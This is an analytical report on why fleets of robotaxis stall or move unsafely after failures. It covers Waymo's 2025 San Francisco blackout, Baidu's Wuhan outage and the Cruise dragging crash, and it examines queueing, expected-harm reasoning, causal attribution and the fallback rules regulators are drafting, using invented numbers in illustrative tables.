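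When Waymo suspended the service, it told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to the depots in waves. It let trips already under way continue, and told Smart Cities Dive that most of them reached their destinations. Waymo has attributed the suspension to the city's advice to stay off the streets and to PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when the power would return. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a document review by Fast Company, adds that Mayor Daniel Lurie had written to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, demanding a halt.

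An order for the whole fleet to pull over is itself a fallback, but it must reach the cars over the network, and it cannot free a car that another one is blocking. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in the images from that evening. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately. GSMinfo's summary mentions six Waymo cars blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocking a road at Alamo Square.

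### How many cars stalled, and for how long

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stopped. At the January hearing, Stoddard called even that number a trade secret, arguing that competitors could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the number voluntarily.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. That averages about 1.9 per car in the area, but Waymo has not said how many different cars stopped this way. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority confused stops with cars when it wrote in its summary of the March hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

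The figure also includes stops unrelated to dark signals. Waymo points out that its logs include cars caught in congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert's review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The company has an interest in making the number look less alarming, but the objection is fair, because an automatic count of two-minute stops in a gridlocked city will include plenty of ordinary traffic.

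According to Waymo, more than 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. The Transportation Authority counts at least 63 of these retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage almost exactly. Some of the cars were parked out of the way of traffic when staff came for them.

How long the stops lasted is much less certain. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, but the true total could be several times that. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, estimates that such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo. Her estimate is for Waymo's incidents in general and is not a measurement of the December 20 stops.

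According to the Transportation Authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Carroll told the supervisors that city responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. However, Waymo and the Transportation Authority both put the confirmed number of cars that responders moved themselves at only two.

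The city also had trouble reporting the stalls and telling Waymo which cars to move first. Its dispatch center called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests for remote assistance had delayed the hotline as well as the cars.

### Did the phone network fail too?

Two days after the blackout, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A Waymo spokesperson then acknowledged that an effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). In its filing five weeks later, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention the phone network.

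The connection cannot have failed everywhere, since the cars kept sending requests, received answers and could act on the order to park. The car drove on after 96 percent of the stops, which is consistent with either an overloaded staff or a weak signal that came and went. Smith's list of possible causes, written before Waymo explained the stalls, included a total loss of communications and remote staff who could reach the cars but had nothing to suggest that the software would accept.

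Overload is therefore the best-supported main cause, and poor reception probably lengthened some of the delays. Calculating by how much would require knowing when each request left a car, reached an assistant and received a reply, and Waymo's public account does not include those times.

### A queue with invented numbers

Remote assistance can quickly go from adequate to overwhelmed, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blacked-out area, each meets 20 dark signals an hour, and each asks for confirmation at one signal in ten. Each moving car then makes two requests an hour, and the fleet makes 1,600. Twenty remote assistants who need one minute per request can answer only 1,200 an hour.

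At first sight the backlog should grow by 400 requests every hour without end. It doesn't, because a car that is waiting meets no further signals and asks nothing new. As more cars stop, fewer requests arrive. The system settles when the cars still moving produce exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

- 1,200 answers an hour ÷ 2 requests an hour per moving car = 600 cars moving
- 800 − 600 = 200 cars standing
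- 200 cars standing ÷ 1,200 answers an hour = 1/6 hour, or 10 minutes per car

At any moment, then, a quarter of the fleet is stopped, with 20 cars getting an answer and 180 waiting for one. The number of stopped cars rises quickly, to about 100 after 20 minutes and about 170 after an hour.

The next table keeps the one-minute answer and changes one or more of the other numbers.

| Cars in the area | How often a car asks | Remote assistants | Cars standing | Time each stands |
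|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 signal in 10 | 20 | about 3 | about 1 minute |
| 800 | 1 signal in 10 | 20 | about 200 | about 10 minutes |
| 1,600 | 1 signal in 10 | 20 | about 1,000 | about 50 minutes |
| 800 | 1 signal in 20 | 20 | about 13 | about 1 minute |
| 800 | 1 signal in 10 | 40 | about 26 | about 1 minute |

With 100 cars the rule is harmless, and engineers who tested it on a fleet of that size would have no reason to doubt it. Once requests exceed what the staff can answer, every additional car ends up in the queue. Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 therefore leaves the number of moving cars at 600 and raises the number standing from 200 to 1,000. Halving how often cars request help in the 800-car fleet cuts the number standing from 200 to about 13.

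Real conditions would probably be worse than this. A car standing in an intersection holds up others, and a crowded scene takes longer to judge. If each answer took two minutes instead of one, the twenty assistants could keep only 300 of the 800 cars moving. Smith adds that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests can produce "spiraling delays" beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

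Waymo described a backlog of this kind on December 20, but the published numbers don't show how it arose. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 had been on duty and each request had taken a minute, they could have answered 4,200 an hour. At that rate, they would have needed less than two hours to answer one request for each of the 7,000 signals the cars crossed that day.

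The number of requests alone therefore doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have been concentrated in a short period, the answers may have taken much longer than a minute, or many of the 70 may have been off duty or busy with other cities. Weak reception could also have contributed. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, which would have helped narrow down the explanations.

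### What Waymo changed

Most of Waymo's repairs reduce how often its cars request remote help. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars inside it proceed more decisively at dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said at the March hearing that such cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is a powerful measure because a moderate drop in requests can clear the backlog entirely.

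Letting the cars proceed without confirmation also removes a check. Waymo introduced the confirmations because its software might misjudge a dark intersection. Whether the cars can now do without them depends on how often remote assistants told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. Waymo doesn't give that number in its filing, but it does say that the cars recognize dead signals confidently in most contexts and did so in the vast majority of cases on December 20.

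Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On December 20, almost an hour passed between the spike and the suspension of service. In the invented example, an hour is long enough for the jam to nearly reach its full size, so an earlier warning would be valuable. The company told the supervisors that it had given hotline dispatchers more training and now sorts operational problems by priority. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

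Critics doubt that a company can rely on remote staff in a large emergency. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the CPUC that no company could keep enough remote operators for events that are unexpected by definition, and he called the blackout a possible "dress rehearsal" for an earthquake. According to a Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings instead wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Koopman asks that companies prove they can handle an earthquake after mishandling a blackout.

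Gruberg's objection is strongest where the company would have to pay people to stand by for a rare event. If only one city is in trouble, staff from other cities could cover part of the shortage. But an earthquake may also bring down the phone network, and then extra operators wouldn't help. The blackout marker also depends on the network, because somebody must send it to the cars.

Tesla's cars in San Francisco kept running that day. Casey Blaine, who represented the company at the January hearing, said they were Level 2 vehicles with a driver in the front seat. Unlike the robotaxis, they had someone on the spot who could decide to go, so the fact that they kept running is little evidence of how Tesla's software would have performed alone.

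### Wuhan, March 2026

The largest mass stall in China so far began among Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 cars stopped, some in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads with fast traffic on both sides.

The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) relays one passenger's account to Chinese media. The car stopped after turning a corner, and a message on its screen said the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came. The passenger pressed the emergency button, was told help was on its way, and eventually opened the door and left. Others were too frightened to get out into the traffic.

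The outage lasted about two hours, according to CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, which also cites a report linking the outage to at least three road accidents. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) mentions videos of stalled robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended. Police reported no injuries. Stopping in the lane of a high-speed road exposes passengers to a danger they would not face at a city intersection.

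It is still unclear why the cars stopped. Police cited a "system malfunction" based on a preliminary investigation, but gave no details. CarExpert reported that Apollo Go blamed "network issues", but four weeks after the event The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that Baidu had yet to comment on the cause. The company may have told passengers about network issues without ever explaining the cause publicly.

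TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports a more specific theory from industry analysts, that a cloud communication problem or a software flaw caused the cars to activate a "safe stop". This would make the Wuhan failure similar to Cruise's server outages, and the sudden halt of so many cars is consistent with it. The theory is still a guess, and the share of cars that stalled doesn't clearly support it. CarExpert puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at around 1,000 cars, so roughly one in ten stalled. A failure of a server that the whole fleet depends on should have stopped more, unless most of the cars were off the road at the time or the fault affected only some of them.

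Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats Wuhan and San Francisco as two examples of the same weakness, dependence on central cloud systems. That diagnosis is doubtful for San Francisco, where, by Waymo's account, its servers kept working but its staff fell behind. A company that duplicated its servers would still be exposed to the staff overload that stopped Waymo.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and ordered a safety review of the industry. Some cities began granting permits again after the review ended in late June, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

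### Shared causes on the street

Many driverless cars can stall at once because they meet the same problem on the street, even without a network or staffing failure. On July 4, 2026, holiday gridlock trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, and some of them ran out of battery (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). Human drivers sat in the same traffic, but a person with a low battery can leave the road early, and a stranded driver can help push the car.

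Heavy rain caused the next stall in San Francisco. On November 18, 2026, Waymo cars blocked several intersections because they could not or would not drive through the water, and the company paused its service around 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). One car stood in a flooded crosswalk while others drove around it. Another idled in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside.

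Nothing Waymo announced after the blackout would obviously have prevented this. The regional marker and the alert both concern dark signals, and streets can flood while signals are working. Engineers can write a similar marker for floods, but they would have to foresee every other cause that could affect many cars at once, in time to prepare for it. They also have less freedom to let cars keep driving in a flood than in a blackout, because driving on can be a more dangerous mistake than stopping. In May 2026 Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

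## Stop in place or clear the road

Engineers who write a fallback maneuver must decide in advance when the car should stop in place and when it should clear the road, and a rule that reduces one danger often increases another. A car that stops in place may hold up an ambulance or be hit by another driver, while a car that clears the lane may run over somebody its software has not detected. The Cruise car on 5th Street dragged a woman along the road when it moved.

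### Why no stopping place is always safe

Stopping in the lane is the simplest fallback, and it is often good enough on a quiet residential street. It may be the worst option on a rail crossing, because a train cannot swerve and needs a long distance to stop. A car whose lidar fails halfway across should usually finish crossing, even with poor sensing, provided there is room on the other side.

A road tunnel may have no shoulder to pull onto. A car stopped in the lane traps the traffic behind it and blocks rescue crews, which matters most if there is a fire. Driving on to the exit is generally better. Waiting for remote help may not work, since phone reception underground can be poor.

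The curb is normally a good place to stop, but at a fire the ladder truck may need that space. If the car moves again, it could drive over a hose or toward a firefighter on foot. A firefighter can wave a human driver back twenty yards, but an ADS has to recognize the gesture and give it priority over the lane markings.

A car with a person underneath it should not move in any direction. After the Cruise crash, according to Koopman, emergency responders used the car's voice link to ask remote staff to immobilize it while they freed the woman. But a car can have a person underneath it and also be in a dangerous place to stop. If it hits a cyclist on a rail crossing and the cyclist ends up underneath, both staying and moving could kill.

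Engineers cannot treat any one stopped state as safe everywhere. Koopman calls the minimal risk condition, the stable stop that a fallback maneuver aims for, "at best, a relative statement". He also rejects the idea that pulling over always reduces risk.

### Comparing the expected harms

One way to decide is to compare expected harms, meaning the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. After a collision, moving at once makes sense only if:

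chance that someone is trapped × harm of moving the car over them < chance of a second crash while waiting × harm of that crash

The table applies this to five collisions. All the numbers are invented. Moving the car with somebody trapped underneath counts as a harm of 100. The car can either move at once or wait one minute for a person to check the scene.

| Collision | Chance someone is trapped | Expected harm of moving | Chance of a second crash | Harm of that crash | Expected harm of waiting | Better choice |
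|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street, pedestrian struck and lost from view | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | Wait |
| City street, parked van scraped, nobody nearby | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | Move |
| Middle lane of a highway, unidentified object struck | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2 | Move |
| Middle lane of a highway, person on foot struck | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2 | Wait |
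| Rail crossing, cyclist struck | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 5 | 500 | 100 | Move |

The car that hit a pedestrian in the city and the car that hit a cyclist on the rail crossing are equally likely to have someone underneath, but because of where they are, the first should stay put and the second should move. On the city street, moving at once makes sense only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. In the middle of the highway, the limit is 1 in 50. At the crossing, staying would be as harmful as moving even if someone were certainly trapped.

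A five-second wait on the city street has an expected harm of only about 0.0008, so skipping it makes sense only if fewer than about one collision in 120,000 leaves somebody trapped. Based on these numbers, the car that scraped the van should also wait five seconds, if that is long enough for somebody to check whether anyone is trapped.

The comparison assumes that whoever checks the scene will find a trapped person. If remote staff miss one trapped person in five, waiting prevents only 80 percent of the harm. In the case of the city pedestrian, it prevents a harm of 8 instead of 10, still far more than the 0.01 it causes.

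The calculation also leaves out the risk of delaying an ambulance. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the stationary car holds up an emergency vehicle during that minute, with a harm of 100. This adds 0.05, raising the expected harm of waiting on the city street from 0.01 to 0.06. The increase strengthens the case for moving the car that scraped the van, but it makes almost no difference after a collision with a pedestrian.

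### What the car would have to know

The chance that somebody is trapped is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because the car has to estimate it when its sensors are least reliable. A person under the bumper is partly hidden from the lidars, so the space may not be empty even if the car detects nobody there.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 collisions with pedestrians leave the person under the car, and that the sensors detect a person there only 30 percent of the time. They miss 70 of those 100 people and correctly find nobody in the other 900 collisions. So the sensors find nobody 970 times, and in 70 of those cases, or about 7 percent, someone is under the car. A clear reading lowers the chance only from 10 percent to about 7 percent, still far above the 1 in 10,000 at which moving becomes reasonable.

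Judging by the parts that Cruise left unredacted, its crash protocol treated an out-of-date object track as a definite side impact and chose the maneuver on that basis, without accounting for this sort of uncertainty. A rule based on expected harm would have needed the software to produce an accurate estimate of the uncertainty in the woman's position.

The chance of a second crash depends on the speed and density of traffic, how visible the stopped car is, and how soon a person can respond. The car can get some of this information from a map and its sensors. The harm also depends on who is inside the stopped car. The Cruise car was empty, so a rear-end collision would have endangered the other driver and the woman on the ground but no passengers in the Cruise car.

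Engineers or regulators have to decide how many minutes of blocked traffic are as bad as one crushed leg, because no sensor can measure that. They make this judgment even if they never write down a number. For example, a hand-written rule to pull over after every side collision implies that people are trapped rarely enough, or that stationary cars are dangerous enough, to make moving worthwhile.

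### Pressure from blocked streets

San Francisco had been complaining about stationary robotaxis well before October 2023. According to Koopman, the city's emergency responders made dozens of complaints over a period of months about blocked roads and disruption at emergency scenes. Only the state can restrict the cars in California, so city officials had to make their case to state regulators. Koopman describes the public hearings at the California Public Utilities Commission as particularly contentious.

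The commission nevertheless gave Cruise and Waymo wider permission to charge for rides in August 2023. The next day, Cruise cars stalled in North Beach. Six days later, on August 17, a Cruise car with a green light failed to yield to a fire truck using its lights and siren, and the two collided. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then limited how many cars Cruise could run. By autumn, the company had strong reasons to keep its cars out of other vehicles' way.

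Koopman writes that Cruise "possibly" programmed its cars to pull over immediately because of criticism for blocking lanes in earlier incidents without injuries. This is conjecture, and he notes that the released report gives no reason for the design beyond the wish to reach a minimal risk condition.

The documented evidence for his suggestion is mixed. Cruise's November 2022 safety report already called for cars with certain malfunctions to pull over, nine months before the commission's decision, so the complaints of summer 2023 cannot explain why the company favored pullovers in general. But Cruise's server outages had blocked streets earlier in 2022, and criticism of those outages could have played a part. Cruise also had a separate protocol for collisions, whose date it has not published.

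There are also ordinary reasons to pull over after a minor collision. California's Vehicle Code requires a human driver whose crash damages only property to stop at the nearest place that will not impede traffic. If the crash injures someone, the driver must stop immediately at the scene. Cruise's protocol made a similar distinction by requiring an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a pedestrian. The company was evidently willing to block a lane when its software recognized that danger.

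Pressure from the city also does little to explain why the car paused for only 0.05 seconds. The complaints were about cars that stood in the way for minutes or hours, and hardly anyone would have noticed a ten-second wait. Public criticism may have made Cruise more inclined to have its cars pull over, but it doesn't explain why Cruise let them do so without a check. Perhaps the engineers trusted the software to interpret the collision correctly. Dated design documents could show the reason, but Cruise has not released any.

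### Waiting for a person to confirm

Koopman proposes that a driverless car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects, regardless of public pressure to clear the lane. In his shorter article, he says the technology is so immature that after a crash with injuries, it is unwise to let the software move the car at all unless a human driver is involved or a remote operator responds very quickly.

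On October 2 the wait would probably have been short, since remote staff connected within seconds, according to Koopman's timeline. One of them recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood". Anyone who saw her legs in the left camera's view before the car moved would have had good reason to keep it still.

About 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classified it as minor, reportedly because remote assistance had described it that way. The reports on the crash do not explain the mistake, and someone may have introduced it while passing the message on. But if the remote staff did think the collision was minor, they might have approved the pullover.

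A remote check therefore depends on what the staff can see and what the company asks them. The first video the car sent to Arizona lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A 14-second video arrived about three minutes after the crash and also left out the dragging. To approve a movement, staff would need live views of the ground on every side of the car. They would also need to answer whether anybody could be near or under it, which is a more specific question than whether the car may pull over.

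The main objection to the proposal is that the car may lose its link to remote assistants. Smith and his co-author Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. After an earthquake, many robotaxis might have minor collisions just as the phone network failed. If each had to wait for permission to move, a rule meant to protect a trapped pedestrian could leave streets blocked across the city.

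A time limit would answer part of this objection. The longest wait worth accepting is the expected harm of moving divided by the expected harm of each minute spent waiting. With the invented numbers from the table, that gives:

- about 6 seconds for the car that scraped the van (0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 minutes)
- about 3 seconds for the car that hit an unidentified object on the highway (0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 minutes)
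- 5 minutes for the car that hit a person on the highway (10 ÷ 2)
- 1,000 minutes for the car that hit a pedestrian in the city (10 ÷ 0.01)

In practice, the last figure means that the car should stay where it is until somebody arrives. Losing the connection does not make it less likely that a person is underneath. A car that has scraped a van can pull over if the remote staff do not answer within a few seconds, but a lack of response is not a reason to move a car that has hit a pedestrian. The objection is strong against making every car wait indefinitely, but much weaker if the wait depends on what the car has hit and where it has stopped.

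Staff overload should be a smaller problem than it was in the blackout of December 2025, because collisions are far rarer than dark traffic signals and a company can handle them first. An earthquake could still cause more collisions than the staff could handle. In the Reuters analysis of the blackout, Koopman and Missy Cummings argue that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, to ensure that they can cope with large failures.

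### What the rules require

Regulators have begun to set requirements for fallbacks, but so far they leave much of the choice between staying and moving to the manufacturer.

*UN Regulation No. 157* covers the approval of cars with automated lane keeping systems, which drive on highways while a person in the driver's seat remains ready to take over. It came into force on January 22, 2021, according to the United Nations treaty register. In the original version, a car whose driver ignored the request to take over would slow to a stop in its lane. Amendments in force since January 4, 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk maneuvers, according to the *UN R157* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The added provisions go with the higher speed because stopping in a lane is much more dangerous at highway speed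 than in the slow traffic regulators first wrote the rule for.

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so they need different rules. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on July 30, and it will take effect unless more than one-fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. The United States does not belong to the underlying agreement, so the regulation would not bind Waymo in San Francisco, although the forum has also prepared a parallel text for countries outside the agreement.

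UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems and show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that Japan's representative told the forum the regulation relies more on such evidence, and on monitoring cars in service, than on strict pass-fail tests. A manufacturer must therefore justify its own fallback maneuvers.

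The draft also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, this does not cover normal interactions such as slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn. Another proposal for the guidance concerns instructions from "road safety agents", which would include police officers. An ADS must have ways to detect and respond to these instructions, and the examples include both "stop after collision" and "move out of way". Manufacturers may meet the requirement through remote staff or by letting the officer drive the car. This lets somebody who can see the street decide what the car should do, but only once that person has arrived, which took responders about eight minutes after the Cruise crash.

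Engineers and regulators have also begun to replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". The new term addresses Koopman's complaint about the old one because it does not imply the lowest possible risk. Smith regrets the change. He has spent four years asking SAE International to add a minimum standard of safety to its definition, so that a stop below that standard would not count, and the word "mitigated" does not imply a minimum either.

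Without a minimum standard, a bad stop can be counted as a successful one. SAE International pointed out in a working paper of April 26, 2026 that the UN text did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The text also did not define an unsafe place. Under that wording, a manufacturer would not have to report a controlled stop on a rail crossing as a failed fallback. Collisions fall under a separate part of the reporting system. Negotiators amended the fallback requirements before the vote in June, so the final text may differ on this point.

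The regulation does not resolve Koopman's proposal. The working group that drafted the regulation listed remote assistance and connectivity as future subjects that the first version did not address.

China has been more specific about clearing the lane. A mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk maneuver if the person in the driver's seat does not take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car still has to judge whether to change lanes in a given situation. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later.

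California's revised rules deal mainly with the opposite problem, a car that blocks the road and doesn't move. The California DMV announced them on April 28, 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. According to the DMV, companies must provide two-way communication links, answer first responders within 30 seconds, and give them access to a manual override. During the blackout, city staff had waited far longer than 30 seconds on Waymo's hotline.

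Local emergency officials can now also order robotaxis out of an area. The company then has two minutes after receiving the order to direct any cars already inside to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A company that ignores the order risks permit restrictions or suspension. Such orders would help at a fire or a blacked-out intersection if the network is working and the cars aren't boxed in. But if a company automatically passes the order to every car, one could start moving with somebody underneath it, so the company needs a way to hold back any car that has just been in a collision.

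The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders. It does not require remote staff to answer a car's own request within that time, or the car to wait for them. The communication requirements may also face a legal challenge. The law firm Covington warns in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that federal law might override the mandatory voice link because it may encroach on vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates.

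California also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, is based on the same idea. Koopman originated it, and the standards organization UL issued it in 2020. A manufacturer following it must identify what could go wrong and show how the design deals with it, but the standard does not prescribe a particular stopping maneuver. For a rule like Cruise's, the manufacturer would need evidence of how often the software records a side impact when the person is actually in front of the wheels.

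## Learned components or hand-written rules

Engineers wrote the rule that sent the Cruise car toward the roadside, but the car applied it because tracking software had located the pedestrian incorrectly. The harm could be blamed on either the rule or the software. One way to decide is to change one factor, keep the rest the same, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Lawyers call this the but-for test.

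In this test, changing one link also changes whatever depends on it, while independent links stay the same. A correct object track would therefore also have produced a correct impact side. The test must also be applied to a specific harm, which here is the dragging. More changes would have prevented the dragging than would have prevented the collision.

### The Cruise dragging, link by link

The table applies the test to Exponent's account of the crash. The answers are inferences, because nobody has published a replay of the crash with these links changed one by one.

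| Link | Origin | Change | Would the car still have dragged her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion prediction | Learned model | When the Nissan hits her, the model forecasts that she may enter the Cruise car's lane | Probably not, because the car could have braked in time |
| Planning check | Not public | The software looks for collisions between other road users and slows down for them | Probably not, for the same reason |
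| Object label | Not public, probably learned | The software labels her a pedestrian throughout | Yes |
| Object track | Not public, probably learned in part | The track places her in front of the bumper | No |
| Impact-side estimate | Not public | The software records a frontal impact | No |
| Severity table | Apparently hand-written | A side collision with a vulnerable road user also leads to an emergency stop | No |
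| Map label | Stored data | The map shows the edge of the outermost lane correctly | Presumably not |
| Rule to hold still | Apparently missing | After touching a possible person, the car stays put until a remote assistant releases it | No, unless the assistant released it too soon |

Seven of the eight changes would probably have kept her from being dragged. Four of those seven correct a piece of information, and three alter what the software does with the information it has.

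The learned prediction model is harder to judge than the table suggests, because it correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the Cruise car's lane in time. Koopman's objection to the car's acceleration at that stage is about how the car used this correct forecast. The model's later forecast was wrong, because when the Nissan hit her, the software was not predicting that she or the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's path.

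Even so, the model's earlier forecasts were consistent with the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, and a better planning check could have used them as a warning.

Koopman's timeline includes a "collision checker" in the Cruise software that predicted an imminent impact 0.41 seconds before contact, about 0.16 seconds before the car sent its brake command. Braking immediately would have made the impact less severe. But Exponent put the last chance to avoid contact at 0.78 seconds beforehand, so the car would still have hit her, and its software would still have had to choose between stopping and pulling over.

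The error in the object track was partly a hardware problem. The car's own body blocked the lidars' view of most of the woman, and training cannot make a network measure what its sensors cannot reach. But the wide-angle camera on the left side had her legs in view from the collision onward. A design that used this camera to locate a person after an impact might have corrected the track before the car moved off. The legible parts of Exponent's text mention only lidar as the collision system's tracking source.

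### Why the pedestrian label made no difference

The car's collision system is as cautious with an unidentified object as with a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out a failure to recognize a person as the reason the car dragged the woman.

The position mattered instead. The next table combines the two possible labels with the two possible positions.

| | Track places her beside the car | Track places her in front of the car |
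|---|---|---|
| Labeled a pedestrian | Pullover | Emergency stop |
| Not identified | Pullover | Emergency stop |

The car would have stayed where it was if it had correctly located what it hit, even without identifying it as a pedestrian. Identifying her as a pedestrian would not have prevented the dragging if the car had still located her beside its door.

The finding covers only the choice of maneuver. The label and the track were both poor because the software had too few consistent detections, so better perception would probably have improved both. Labels may also have mattered at other moments. For example, if the software had identified the legs under the car as a person's during the pullover, it would have had a reason to brake.

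Exponent's finding also shows a hand-written rule making up for unreliable perception. Cruise's engineers evidently expected that the software would sometimes fail to identify what the car had hit, so they chose a cautious default for those cases. The legible text shows no sign of a similar precaution for position. When detections of a nearby object became patchy, the system used the last available track. A second default, such as "if the track is unreliable, assume a frontal impact", would have triggered an emergency stop on October 2 without better perception, provided the software could tell that the track was unreliable.

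With such a default, cars would stop in the lane after some collisions where they could safely have pulled over. The engineers had already accepted this drawback for unidentified objects.

### What counts as "the" cause

Several single changes each prevent the dragging because the car moved only when four conditions were all true:

- The software recorded a side impact.
- The table prescribed a pullover for a side impact with a vulnerable road user.
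- The software judged that the car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop.
- No other rule held the car still.

Removing any one of the four leaves the car stationary, so all four count as causes under the test, which does not distinguish one of them as *the* cause.

Exponent's engineers wrote that "it is not possible to assign a single root cause to this incident", because the interactions were too complex. They still named the false reading of a side impact as a root cause of the car's movement after the first stop. That choice makes sense if one treats the response table as given. Cruise wanted the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, and the false reading is the point where the car departed from that design.

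Koopman expects errors in maps and in perception after a crash, so he blames a design that relies on both to let the car move by itself. He and Exponent agree on nearly all the facts about the car's movement, but they disagree about which parts of the system it was reasonable to rely on.

Koopman's choice is the better guide for a company deciding what to repair. Suppose that 1,000 collisions each leave a person under the front of a car, and that the software misclassifies 100 of them as side impacts. Of those 100 cars, 60 are in an inner lane and drive toward the roadside, 2 are already in the outermost lane but start moving because of a map error, and 38 stay where they are. The 62 cars that move each drag a person.

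- Correcting every map label reduces the number to 60.
- Halving the number of misread impacts reduces it to 31.
- Changing the table so that the car stays put after any collision with a vulnerable road user reduces it to 0.

A correct map label, a correct reading or a different table would each have spared the woman on 5th Street. For people in later collisions, changing the table matters far more than correcting the map. It is also the only one of the three fixes that relies on what the software got right that night, which was registering a collision and putting the object in the cautious class.

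### Moving after a true side impact

If the car merely received bad information, the severity table could still be defensible. That depends on what would have happened if the woman really had been at the side of the car.

A person struck by the side of a car may still be in its path, since someone who falls beside the front door is lying ahead of the rear wheel. In the United States the outermost lane is on the right, so a car pulling over may also move toward a cyclist who has hit its right side and fallen there. Cruise's software distinguished left impacts from right ones, but the company blacked out the part that would show whether the response differed.

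The table also seems to have used the wrong measure. Cruise chose the maneuver partly by ranking collisions on how likely they were to injure someone. But whether it is safe to move depends on where the person is now, and someone can end up under a wheel after a gentle knock or well clear of the car after a violent one. The blacked-out passages may describe other conditions that reduced this problem, though none kept the car still on October 2.

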